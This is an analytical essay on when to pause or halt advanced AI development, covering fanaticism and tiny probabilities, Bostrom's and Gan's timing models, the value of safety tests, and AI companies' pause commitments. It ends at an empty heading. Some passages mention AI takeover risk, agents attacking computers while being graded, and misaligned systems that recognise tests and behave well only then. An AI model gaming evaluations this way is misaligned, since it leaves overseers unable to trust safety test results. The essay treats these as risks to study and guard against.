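*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. In its example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks excellent. After 693 trades you have about an even chance of getting anything, and after 50,000 you have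 less than one chance in 10^21.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if, on it, some trade like these is not worth making however large the payoff. They call a theory *reckless* if it implies that any sure thing is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff, which is nearly what Wilkinson means by fanaticism. Anyone who rejects both kinds of theory must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

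The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, as Jones does for the value of a year of life. But if the total value of the world has a ceiling, how much good we can do today depends on what has already happened. Wilkinson objects that someone might then need to study ancient Egypt before making a moral decision that could not affect it. Beckstead and Thomas add that a ceiling also favors some long shots. In a utopia with an excellent recorded history, further benefits would add almost no value. An action that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true could then be better than one that helps everyone if the history books are right.

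Recklessness has problems too. The St. Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless player would therefore give back any finite prize they won for another try. Beckstead and Thomas also show, under a few weak assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to a certainty of any finite good.

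Most people would still rather give up fanaticism than drink the potion. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, is more willing to trust common sense. He argues that some objections to moderate views apply only to the less plausible versions of those views, and that the remaining objections apply to fanaticism too.

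Even a fanatic, who gives great weight to tiny chances of paradise, need not favor a risky program. If people can resume development after a halt, continuing and halting both offer a chance of the same enormous prize, and the fanatic should take the larger chance. The fanatic should presumably also give great weight to tiny chances that the program causes a disaster far worse than extinction.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

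An obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Smith argues that people can't measure probabilities exactly, so a reasonable rule must let them treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the cutoff for "very close" would need its own margin, and so would each cutoff after it, until people could ignore every probability.

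Monton points out that we live only once, and too briefly for long shots to average out. Wilkinson finds this fairly persuasive for decisions about one's own life, but less so for moral decisions, because many people make them and their long shots can average out together. That reply is weak for a program that could destroy humanity, because extinction would leave nobody to take further gambles.

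The simplest threshold rule doesn't work. Beckstead and Thomas explain that an even chance of ten happy years covers countless ways those years might go, each improbable enough for the rule to ignore. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore an unlikely state of the world won't care whether they run a small risk or a much smaller one.

A better version, *tail discounting*, ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end. But it implies that saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out that someone who follows the rule could pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either brings back fanatical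 choices or leads to circular preferences.

Even if one of these rules were right, it would rarely justify dismissing a small gain. Suppose research raises a program's chance of success from 35 to 35.001 percent. If we ignore the best and worst 0.01 percent of outcomes, the gain is almost unchanged, because success and disaster both remain likely. But if the program had only a 0.005 percent chance of success, the rule would treat success as impossible. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a broader version of this argument, in which she contends that there is still a case for improving the distant future even if we discount tiny probabilities.

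A rule that also ignores small gains in probability is difficult to defend, as Tarsney (2026) shows in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. Suppose there are a million equally likely states of the world, and the rule ranks a small benefit in every state above any change that affects only one state. Under this rule, it is an improvement to add one small benefit to every state and take a million away from one of them. But if this is done once for each state, every state gains a million benefits and loses a million, so a�series of improvements leaves everything as it was.

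Tarsney concludes that reasonable people may differ in how much weight they give to long shots, as long as they avoid the extremes. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, notes that most rules that would excuse us from mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future would also excuse us from wearing seatbelts or building safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks it naive to prioritize preventing extinction if the chance of succeeding is one in a quadrillion. The dispute over fanaticism matters most when the odds of success are tiny and halting the program would permanently rule out the payoff, and it makes little difference for programs with moderate odds.

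### When the estimated gain may have the wrong sign

Small gains are also hard to estimate. Suppose a study estimates that a research project raises the probability of success by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 1 point. If the errors follow a normal curve and we know nothing else about the project, there is a 46 percent chance that the project lowers the probability of success.

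Someone who maximizes expected value considers the project's average effect, not how often it does harm. The project raises the chance of success by an average of 0.84 percentage points in the 54 percent of cases where it helps, and lowers it by an average of 0.76 points in the other 46 percent. The expected gain is 0.1 point, so if success is worth 100, the project is worth funding at any cost below 0.1. The halting test also depends only on the expected chance of success.

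The error does matter if we know something about similar projects. Suppose their true gains cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The study is so noisy by comparison that we should give its estimate a weight of only 1/26, which reduces our best guess from 0.1 to about 0.004 points. If similar projects had instead lowered the chance of success by 0.05 points on average, our best guess would be a loss of about 0.04 points, and the project would not be worth doing even if it were free.

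Choosing the most promising of many projects creates a further bias, which decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*. If a funder estimates the gains from 100 worthless projects with a standard error of 1 point, the highest estimate will average about 2.5 points. If the true gains instead vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest estimate will average about 2.6 points, but that project's true gain will average only about 0.1.

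The apparent winner is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally precise, and the correction only shows how little the funder should pay for it. But the correction can change the choice when some estimates are more precise than others. For example, a project with an estimated gain of 0.5 points and a standard error of 0.2 is a better choice than the apparent winner, because half of its estimated gain remains after the correction.

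The same bias can lead a developer to continue a program when halting is better. Suppose the program has a 38 percent chance of success, and halting is worth as much as a 40 percent chance. The developer might add the winner's estimated gain of 2.6 points, get 40.6 percent, and decide to continue. With the corrected gain of 0.1 points, the chance of success is 38.1 percent, so halting is better.

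## How long a halt is worth its cost

A fixed value of 40 suits a halt with no date for resuming. If people intend to resume, the value of stopping depends on how much safer the program becomes and what they lose or risk during the wait. They are then choosing when to go ahead, with a permanent halt as the longest possible delay.

### The simplest waiting rule

A 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, includes two risks. The first is the probability *r* that launching superintelligence, meaning putting it into full operation, ends in disaster. Safety research lowers *r* at a proportional rate *g* per year. The second is a background risk *m*, the yearly chance that something else makes success impossible before the launch. The goal is to maximize the probability of eventual success.

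After a wait of *t* years, the overall chance of success is the chance that nothing else has gone wrong, e^(−*mt*), times the chance that the launch goes well, 1 − *r*. Waiting slightly longer raises the second chance at a rate of *gr* a year. It also costs *m*(1 − *r*) a year, because the background danger may destroy a success that was already available with probability 1 − *r*. Waiting pays as long as the first rate exceeds the second, and they are equal when

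*r* = *m*/(*m* + *g*).

The rule is therefore to wait until the launch risk falls to this level, and to launch immediately if it is already lower.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and *m*, the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence arrives, is 0.025, as it is for someone who can expect to live another 40 years. If *g* is 0.10, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent. The risk takes ln(50/20)/0.10, or about 9 years, to fall that far.

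| Safety progress (*g*) | Background danger (*m*) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 71% | none | 50% |
| 0.03 | 0.025 | 45% | 3 years | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 20% | 9 years | 64% |
| 0.30 | 0.025 | 8% | 6 years | 79% |
| 1.00 | 0.025 | 2.4% | 3 years | 90% |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 1% | 39 years | 95% |

The wait is short when progress is either slow or fast. When *g* is 0.01, a year of research lowers the launch risk by half a percentage point, but the background danger lowers the chance of success by 1.25 points, so even one year's delay isn't worthwhile. When *g* is 1, research removes most of the risk within three years, and removing the rest isn't worth a longer wait. With these starting odds, the wait is longest, at just over nine years, when *g* is about 0.085.

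The starting risk affects how long to wait but not the risk at which to launch. If it were 90 percent instead of 50, the wait at *g* = 0.10 would be 15 years, and the launch would still come when the risk had fallen to 20 percent.

The last row uses a different background danger, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Even if they agreed on every fact about AI, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 39 years and accept a 1 percent risk, while someone who cares about living to see the benefits would wait 9 years and accept a 20 percent risk.

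The rule treats a late success as no worse than an early one and gives no value to the years before the launch. Under the rule, a permanent halt is therefore never the best choice, because a constant background danger would eventually destroy everything and even a 1 percent chance of success is better than none. The rule also assumes that research progresses steadily, that an unlaunched system is harmless, and that someone can choose the launch date.

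### What people lose while they wait

Bostrom's own timing model adds up the years of life people can expect before and after the launch. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *g*), where *m*₀ is the death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the much lower rate after success. This is the waiting rule with a small correction, because some people would still die after success. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. In this model a permanent halt can be best, for example when the launch is 99 percent likely to kill everyone and research makes no progress.

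The wait also depends on how people value time. Bostrom gives these results for a starting risk of 50 percent, with each row adding an assumption to the one above:

| What people value | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
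| Life after success twice as much | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years less as life gets longer | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the distant centuries that success would add count for little, while the danger of dying soon counts almost fully. But if life after success would be much better, an impatient person also wants it sooner, which shortens the wait. These judgments hardly matter when research is fast, but when it is slow they can change the answer from launching today to waiting a generation.

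### Speed first, then a short pause

Safety research may not proceed at a steady rate. Bostrom's multiphase model divides the time before launch into two phases, before and after a system is ready to deploy. In Phase 1, researchers have only weaker systems to study, so progress is moderate. In Phase 2, they can examine the real system, run it under restrictions, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

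The windfall runs out as researchers solve the easier problems. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then several years at roughly the Phase 1 rate, and very slow progress after that.

The waiting rule shows why this favors a short pause at the end. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent when the system is ready, and research lowers it at a rate of 2 a year for three months, 0.7 for the next year, and 0.1 after that. Fifteen months of work bring the risk down to 15 percent. Once the rate falls to 0.1, with a background danger of 0.025, waiting is worthwhile only if the launch risk is above 20 percent, so the pause should end after those fifteen months. The same fifteen months of work in Phase 1, at a rate of 0.1, would have lowered the risk only from 50 to 44 percent.

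Hurrying through Phase 1 can even raise the overall chance of success. Suppose the risk is 60 percent today, falls at a rate of 0.1 during development, and then falls as before during a fifteen-month pause. If development takes five years, the overall chance of success is 76 percent. If it takes one year, the launch is riskier, at 16 percent instead of 11, but fewer people die while waiting and the overall chance is 79 percent. Bostrom, who calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", likewise finds that for many settings of his model it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

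The case for speed depends on counting ordinary deaths and on faster development not being more dangerous in itself. With a background danger of 0.001 instead of 0.025, the slower route in this example does better, by 88 percent to 83.

Background danger may also change. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly, since they could, for example, spread the ability to make biological weapons, while new medicines need long trials. Higher death rates would shorten the best pause, but a breakthrough against aging would lengthen it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, a launch 50 years away might be best, because most of them could expect to live that long. Bostrom also studies a version in which the length of the pause depends on the results of safety tests.

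### How a pause can backfire

A perfectly timed pause may not be available. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when doing so would help. Badly written rules might produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the dangers. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects if the rules exempt national security. Enforcement might require a powerful system of control that remains after it is no longer needed, and unused computing power might make progress more explosive once the pause ends.

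He also explains how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. A swimmer who has decided to swim may balk at the cold water at every attempt. The people in charge of a launch might likewise postpone it each time the date came around. This could happen even if everyone were consistent, because those in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, and such people gain from waiting.

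The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company can delay its own launch only until a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, particularly if a political movement had made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

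Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, but even a modest one would matter. If each year of the pause brought a 2 percent chance that it became permanent, the background danger would rise from 0.1 to 2.1 percent a year for someone who cares only about humanity's survival and regards a permanent ban as a total loss. Their best wait would fall from 39 years to about 11. Someone who thinks a world without superintelligence would be nearly as good would hardly change their plans.

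### Proposals to slow the leading companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four ways for the US government to slow AI development:

- a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the companies publish;
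- a rule that only older models, perhaps those at least nine months old, may help with AI research;
- a cap on risk, for example 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group thinks the cap would be best if assessors could apply it well, since companies would have to slow down only when doing so reduced the danger. In the group's scenario of an eighteen-month climb to AI that outperforms top experts, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed. A cap could lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain how hard alignment is. Three companies each running a 1 percent risk a month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion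 chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

On the group's own blog, Westover (2026) disputes that such a cap would work. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* compares it to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors under commercial pressure might approve dangerous models. If that is right, the 40 percent estimate is too optimistic.

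In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capability research to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use the time to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

### What a month's pause is worth

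In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan builds a model around the AI Futures Project's example. A leading AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *K*, which protects every later model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*K*).

The state hazard comes from the model already in use, and the step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to *K* halves both hazards.

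How fast *K* grows depends on *safety productivity*, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Nobody has measured it, so Gan infers a value by assuming that the policy that lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent is equivalent to a year's pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent of computing power going to safety research. What is learned in that year must cut the full-speed cumulative hazard from 1.386 (a 75 percent risk) to 0.493. The year itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511 (a 40 percent risk). This requires *K* to grow by 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

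The value of a short pause follows from the same quantities:

value of a month = learning rate × remaining hazard − hazard of standing still.

At the start, a month's learning saves 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, of cumulative hazard. Keeping the first model in use for the extra month costs 0.002, so the month is worth 0.117. A one-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Gan's formulas give these values later on:

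| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month's learning | Added by standing still | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

After month 15.9, pausing at the usual research share makes catastrophe more likely. Most of the danger is still ahead then, but the model in use is so dangerous that running it for another month adds more risk than a month's learning can remove. The calculation assumes that the model stays in use during the pause. A company that could safely shut it down would avoid much of that added risk, but would lose the chance to study the model in operation.

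A pause does more good if safety research receives the computing power that capability research would have used. This raises safety research's share from 5 to 55 percent, but learning speeds up only 2.16 times, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and that half of the usual learning happens without dedicated computing power. A year-long pause of this kind at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, if the company afterwards develops no faster than it would have without the pause.

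### Pausing early or late

The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are smart enough to help with alignment. Bostrom also wants the pause near the end. But in Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause does the most good at the very beginning. Three quarters of the danger in that scenario comes in the last three months, which is a reason to build up knowledge before the dangerous models exist.

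The year's pause with extra research removes about 1.23 of the original 1.39 in cumulative hazard. By month 12, only 1.23 is left, so a pause that began later could not remove more, even if it made the rest of development perfectly safe.

Gan also tests conditions that favor delaying the pause. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start is still month 0. If half of the knowledge becomes useless as models change, the best time is month 2.1, but the benefit of waiting is negligible. If both happen, the best time is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk instead of the 30 percent left by an immediate pause. Even then, choosing the wrong date adds much less risk than not pausing.

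Suppose research in month 12 were ten times as productive as at the start, as a windfall like Bostrom's might make it. A one-month pause in month 12 would then remove about 0.70 of cumulative hazard, compared with 0.11 at the start. Someone who expects to get only a few weeks of pause should therefore save them until research is most productive, while someone who can get a year should probably start sooner.

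The two models also differ on how dangerous it is to study a finished system. In Bostrom's model, the danger of misalignment comes at launch, so a system under study does no harm itself. In Gan's model, a company faces a growing risk from every AI system it operates. In 2026, a swarm of agents attacked unrelated computers while OpenAI's software was still grading the agents, so a system can do damage before its launch. A late pause is much safer if developers can contain the system they are studying.

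### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to guarantee that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no advance in capability is delayed by more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the government to meet both guarantees. He sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month in total, or about 0.016 for each of three companies.

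He first finds the level of productivity below which no policy can work. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it under the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. At the productivity he inferred, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all 5.8 take 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times the inferred value.

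This bound is generous because it assumes the company devotes everything to safety, in which case it would never build the final model. Gan next describes a policy that would work, in which the company first spends a year on safety research alone. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can then follow its original development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the rest into safety. The company keeps both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the inferred value. The requirement is higher than 0.57 because development uses some of the computing power and the last advances bring step risk. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

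The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent if productivity is 0.69 and 2 percent if it is the full inferred value. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, which loses 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the inferred value, a less costly version of the halt would lose 4.1 percent and leave an 8 percent risk.

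The simple year's pause that leaves a 15 percent risk would break the ceiling, because it lowers the final model's hazard from 1.20 to about 0.13 a month, still more than twice the ceiling. Keeping to the ceiling does not guarantee a low total risk either. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policy does much better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

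If research turns out to be weak, a promise to pause for a fixed time leaves more danger, while a promise to keep the monthly danger at a fixed ceiling causes more delay. Gan simulates a company that slows down just enough to obey the ceiling. The delay is 25 months if research is half as productive as inferred, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government worried about a rival a year behind would be unlikely to wait that long.

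### If research is less productive than hoped

The bounds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of 8.3 percent, Gan's estimate, derived from other people's judgments, of how much later hazard is removed each month. They correspond to removing about 4.8 and 5.8 percent a month. The figures of 75 and 40 percent, the eighteen months and the year's lead all come from the AI Futures Project's example, but Gan chose to treat its risk cap as a year's pause. Lengthening the climb to 36 months lowers the bounds only slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59. We can't tell from this kind of calculation whether the true productivity is above or below the bounds.

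People who follow the field closely seem to disagree widely about how productive safety research is. Amodei has argued that safety researchers working with current models can achieve much more than their predecessors could a few years earlier. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI's help. At Gan's inferred productivity, a pause of about 28 months with extra research would reduce the risk to 2 percent. Lifland must therefore expect research to be much less productive or its returns to diminish more sharply.

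If research has no effect, slowing down only adds state risk. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares that delayed the end of the climb by a year would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The halting test is less demanding than the ceiling. On the common scale, continuing at full speed with a 75 percent risk is worth 25, so halting, at 40, is better. A year's pause with extra research raises that value to 85. If research is half as productive as Gan inferred and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the value is about 62. It falls to 40 when research is about a fifth as productive. If research is more productive than that, pausing and then continuing is better than a halt with no end date, ignoring the benefits lost during the year. So a government might have good reason to choose the pause even if it could not promise to keep the ceiling.

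Many AI researchers think the danger is much lower than 75 percent, with survey medians of 5 to 10 percent. In his companion paper, Gan applies the same proportional reduction in hazard to lower starting risks. A year's pause at the usual research share would lower a 10 percent risk to 3.8 percent and a 5 percent risk to 1.9 percent. Continuing is better than halting in either case, but the pause may still be worthwhile. For someone with 40 years left to live, waiting a year reduces the chance of seeing the benefits by about 2.5 percent. The pause is clearly worth that loss at a starting risk of 10 percent, and only just worth it at 5 percent.

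## When research results are worth having

Safety research can make a system safer. It can also show whether a system is safe, or whether anyone is likely to solve alignment. Because a finding of the second kind doesn't change the system, it helps only if it leads someone to make a better decision.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by choosing after a result instead of before it. Suppose the world may be in one of several states. State *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, and action *a* is worth *v*(*a*, *i*) in that state. Someone who must choose now takes the action with the highest average value, while someone who will learn the true state first can take the best action for each state. The value of perfect information is the difference:

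VPI = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ maxₐ *v*(*a*, *i*) − maxₐ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *v*(*a*, *i*).

Real research gives only evidence about the state. After seeing a result *r*, the decision-maker revises the probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected value, written E, in light of that result. The value of imperfect information is

VII = Σᵣ P(*r*) maxₐ E[*v*(*a*) | *r*] − maxₐ E[*v*(*a*)].

If the same action is best after every possible result, this value is zero, however surprising the result might be. The first term is then that action's average value across all the results, which equals its expected value today, so the two terms cancel. The result might still help researchers choose their next project or persuade a rival to stop, but those are separate decisions.

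Either value can be negative only for someone who responds badly to evidence, because someone who responds sensibly could ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is tractable, meaning that researchers can probably solve it in time. If the program continues, its chance of success is 90 percent if alignment is tractable and 5 percent if it isn't. If success is worth 100, disaster 0 and halting 40, continuing is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5, so halting is much better.

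A perfect test would tell the developer whether alignment is tractable. The developer would continue if it is, which is worth 90, and halt if it isn't, which is worth 40. The average is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 40 = 45, so perfect information adds 5. No research into this question can be worth more than that to someone choosing between continuing and halting.

Now take a test that passes 80 percent of tractable cases and 10 percent of intractable ones:

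| | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable | 8% | 2% |
| Intractable | 9% | 81% |

Passing the test raises the chance that alignment is tractable from 10 percent to 8/17, or about 47 percent. Continuing is then worth 45, slightly more than the 40 from halting. After a failure the chance is only 2.4 percent, and the developer should halt. The probability of a pass is 0.17, so the plan to continue only after a pass is worth 0.17 × 45 + 0.83 × 40 = 40.85, which is 0.85 more than halting without the test.

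If the test passes 15 percent of intractable cases instead of 10, it has no value, because the developer should halt whatever the result. Even after a pass, the chance that alignment is tractable is only 37 percent, which makes continuing worth 36.6, less than halting is worth.

The test is so sensitive to false passes because intractable cases are nine times as common as tractable ones. Let *s* be the share of tractable cases that pass and *f* the share of intractable cases that pass. Continuing gains 90 − 40 = 50 in a tractable case and loses 40 − 5 = 35 in an intractable one, so the test adds

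0.1 × 50*s* − 0.9 × 35*f* = 5*s* − 31.5*f*,

or zero if this is negative. The value disappears once *f* exceeds 12.7 percent. Removing one percentage point of false passes is worth as much as adding 6.3 points of correct ones. A stricter test that passed only 60 percent of tractable cases but just 2 percent of intractable ones would add 2.37, nearly three times as much as the original.

False passes may also become more common as AI improves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A misaligned system that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would pass about as often as an aligned one, so the test results would be worthless.

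How much the test is worth also depends on what the decision-maker believed beforehand:

| Starting chance that alignment is tractable | Best choice without a test | Perfect test adds | 80/10 test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Halt | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10% | Halt | 5 | 0.85 |
| 40% | Halt | 20 | 13.9 |
| 60% | Continue | 14 | 6.6 |
| 80% | Continue | 7 | 0 |

The test can change the decision only for people who start out between about 8 and 76 percent confident that the problem is tractable. Anyone below that range would halt even after a pass, and anyone above it would continue even after a failure. To change the decisions of both the pessimist at 5 percent and the optimist at 80, a test would have to be more accurate, for example by passing 90 percent of tractable cases and 5 percent of intractable ones. People who disagree this much could learn something by working out, before anyone runs a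 test, which results would change their decisions.

### Pressing on after a failure

So far the developer has always halted when the test failed. Suppose instead that the developer continues after a failure with probability *e*. Continuing at that point is worth about 7, which is 33 less than halting, and the test fails 83 percent of the time, so the expected loss is about 27.35*e*. This loss cancels the test's value of 0.85 when *e* reaches 0.85/27.35, or 3.1 percent. Even a perfect test loses its whole value of 5 if the developer would continue after about 16 percent of failures.

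The loss arises because waiting for the result keeps the program running and its staff, investors and equipment in place. Someone who could halt the program today should continue it for this test only if they are about 97 percent sure that it would stop after a failure. They should be even more certain if the test is expensive or the systems are dangerous to run in the meantime.

The same test looks very different to someone who can't halt the program. If the developer would otherwise continue, the starting value is 13.5, and a test whose result the developer obeys only half the time raises it to about 27. As with funding alignment research, someone can therefore welcome the test and still think the program should stop.

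### Bostrom's model with repeated tests

Developers test a system many times while they work on it, so Bostrom adds repeated tests to his model of the pause between building a system capable of superintelligence and launching it. In the model, nobody knows how risky a launch would be when the system is first ready. The chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later.

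Researchers run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by 20 percent from its level at the last test. Bostrom reasons that people who make a system safer also learn how to probe it. Researchers have run about ten tests by the time the risk has fallen by 90 percent, and tests become less frequent as progress slows. If the risk at the time of a test is *r*, the system fails with probability *r* and passes with probability 1 − *r*.

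The test results matter early. Safety work alone lowers the average risk from 50 percent to 40 percent by the first test and 32 percent by the second. Passing the first test lowers the estimate further, to about 24 percent, because safer systems are more likely to pass, while failing it raises the estimate to 64 percent. After two passes the estimate is 13 percent, and after two failures it is 56 percent.

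Anyone who had fixed a launch date in advance would have to treat those two situations alike, so the solution to Bostrom's model is a policy, a rule for deciding at each moment whether to launch or keep working, given all the results so far. He finds it by working backward from the last possible date in steps of about 18 days. At each step he compares the value of launching with the expected value of waiting, including what the next test might reveal. Under this policy, systems that keep passing tests launch earlier than those that keep failing.

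The policy usually recommends launching within a year or two, unless the system was very risky to begin with. Bostrom compares it with the best fixed pause for someone who starts with the same beliefs but sees no test results. Testing raises expected utility in every one of his scenarios. It can do this by lowering the risk at launch or by allowing an earlier launch at a somewhat higher risk.

Bostrom attributes the small percentage gains partly to how few tests he allows and how insensitive they are. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent, so a pass does little to distinguish them. The tests are much better at exposing very risky systems. Bostrom also assumes that the tests err independently, which is generous. If a system had learned to recognize tests, researchers might learn little more from ten passes than from one.

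Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results. His model assumes they are.

### What the companies have promised

The leading developers have all published frameworks for what they will do if their models become too dangerous, but their promises to stop have become weaker or more conditional.

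Anthropic made the clearest promise. Its original 2023 policy divided models into safety levels. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and in February 2026 it rewrote it without the commitment to pause.

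The version that took effect in July 2026 gives the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, Anthropic argues, the world might become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Its promises to delay now depend on what competitors do. They apply only to "highly capable" models, such as those that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost:

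- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

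Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The promise to delay while in the lead may rarely apply. Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months.

Amodei made a broader promise in November 2026. He believes AI can be built safely, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He didn't say what evidence would convince it. In the worked example, this would be like promising to act on a failed test without saying which results count as failure.

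*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. That goes too far, because a company can keep a conditional promise. But anyone who relied on the 2023 commitment when deciding whether the program should continue would have overestimated the chance that it would stop.

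OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also stated that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

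Google DeepMind's May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews from public launches to some large internal deployments.

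All three companies have therefore said publicly that a rival's behavior could change what they do about a dangerous model. There may be good reasons for that, but it means the chance that a company will continue after a bad test result depends partly on people outside the company. In the example, a 3.1 percent chance of continuing was enough to make the test worthless.

### OpenAI's slowdown and GPT-6.1 Astra

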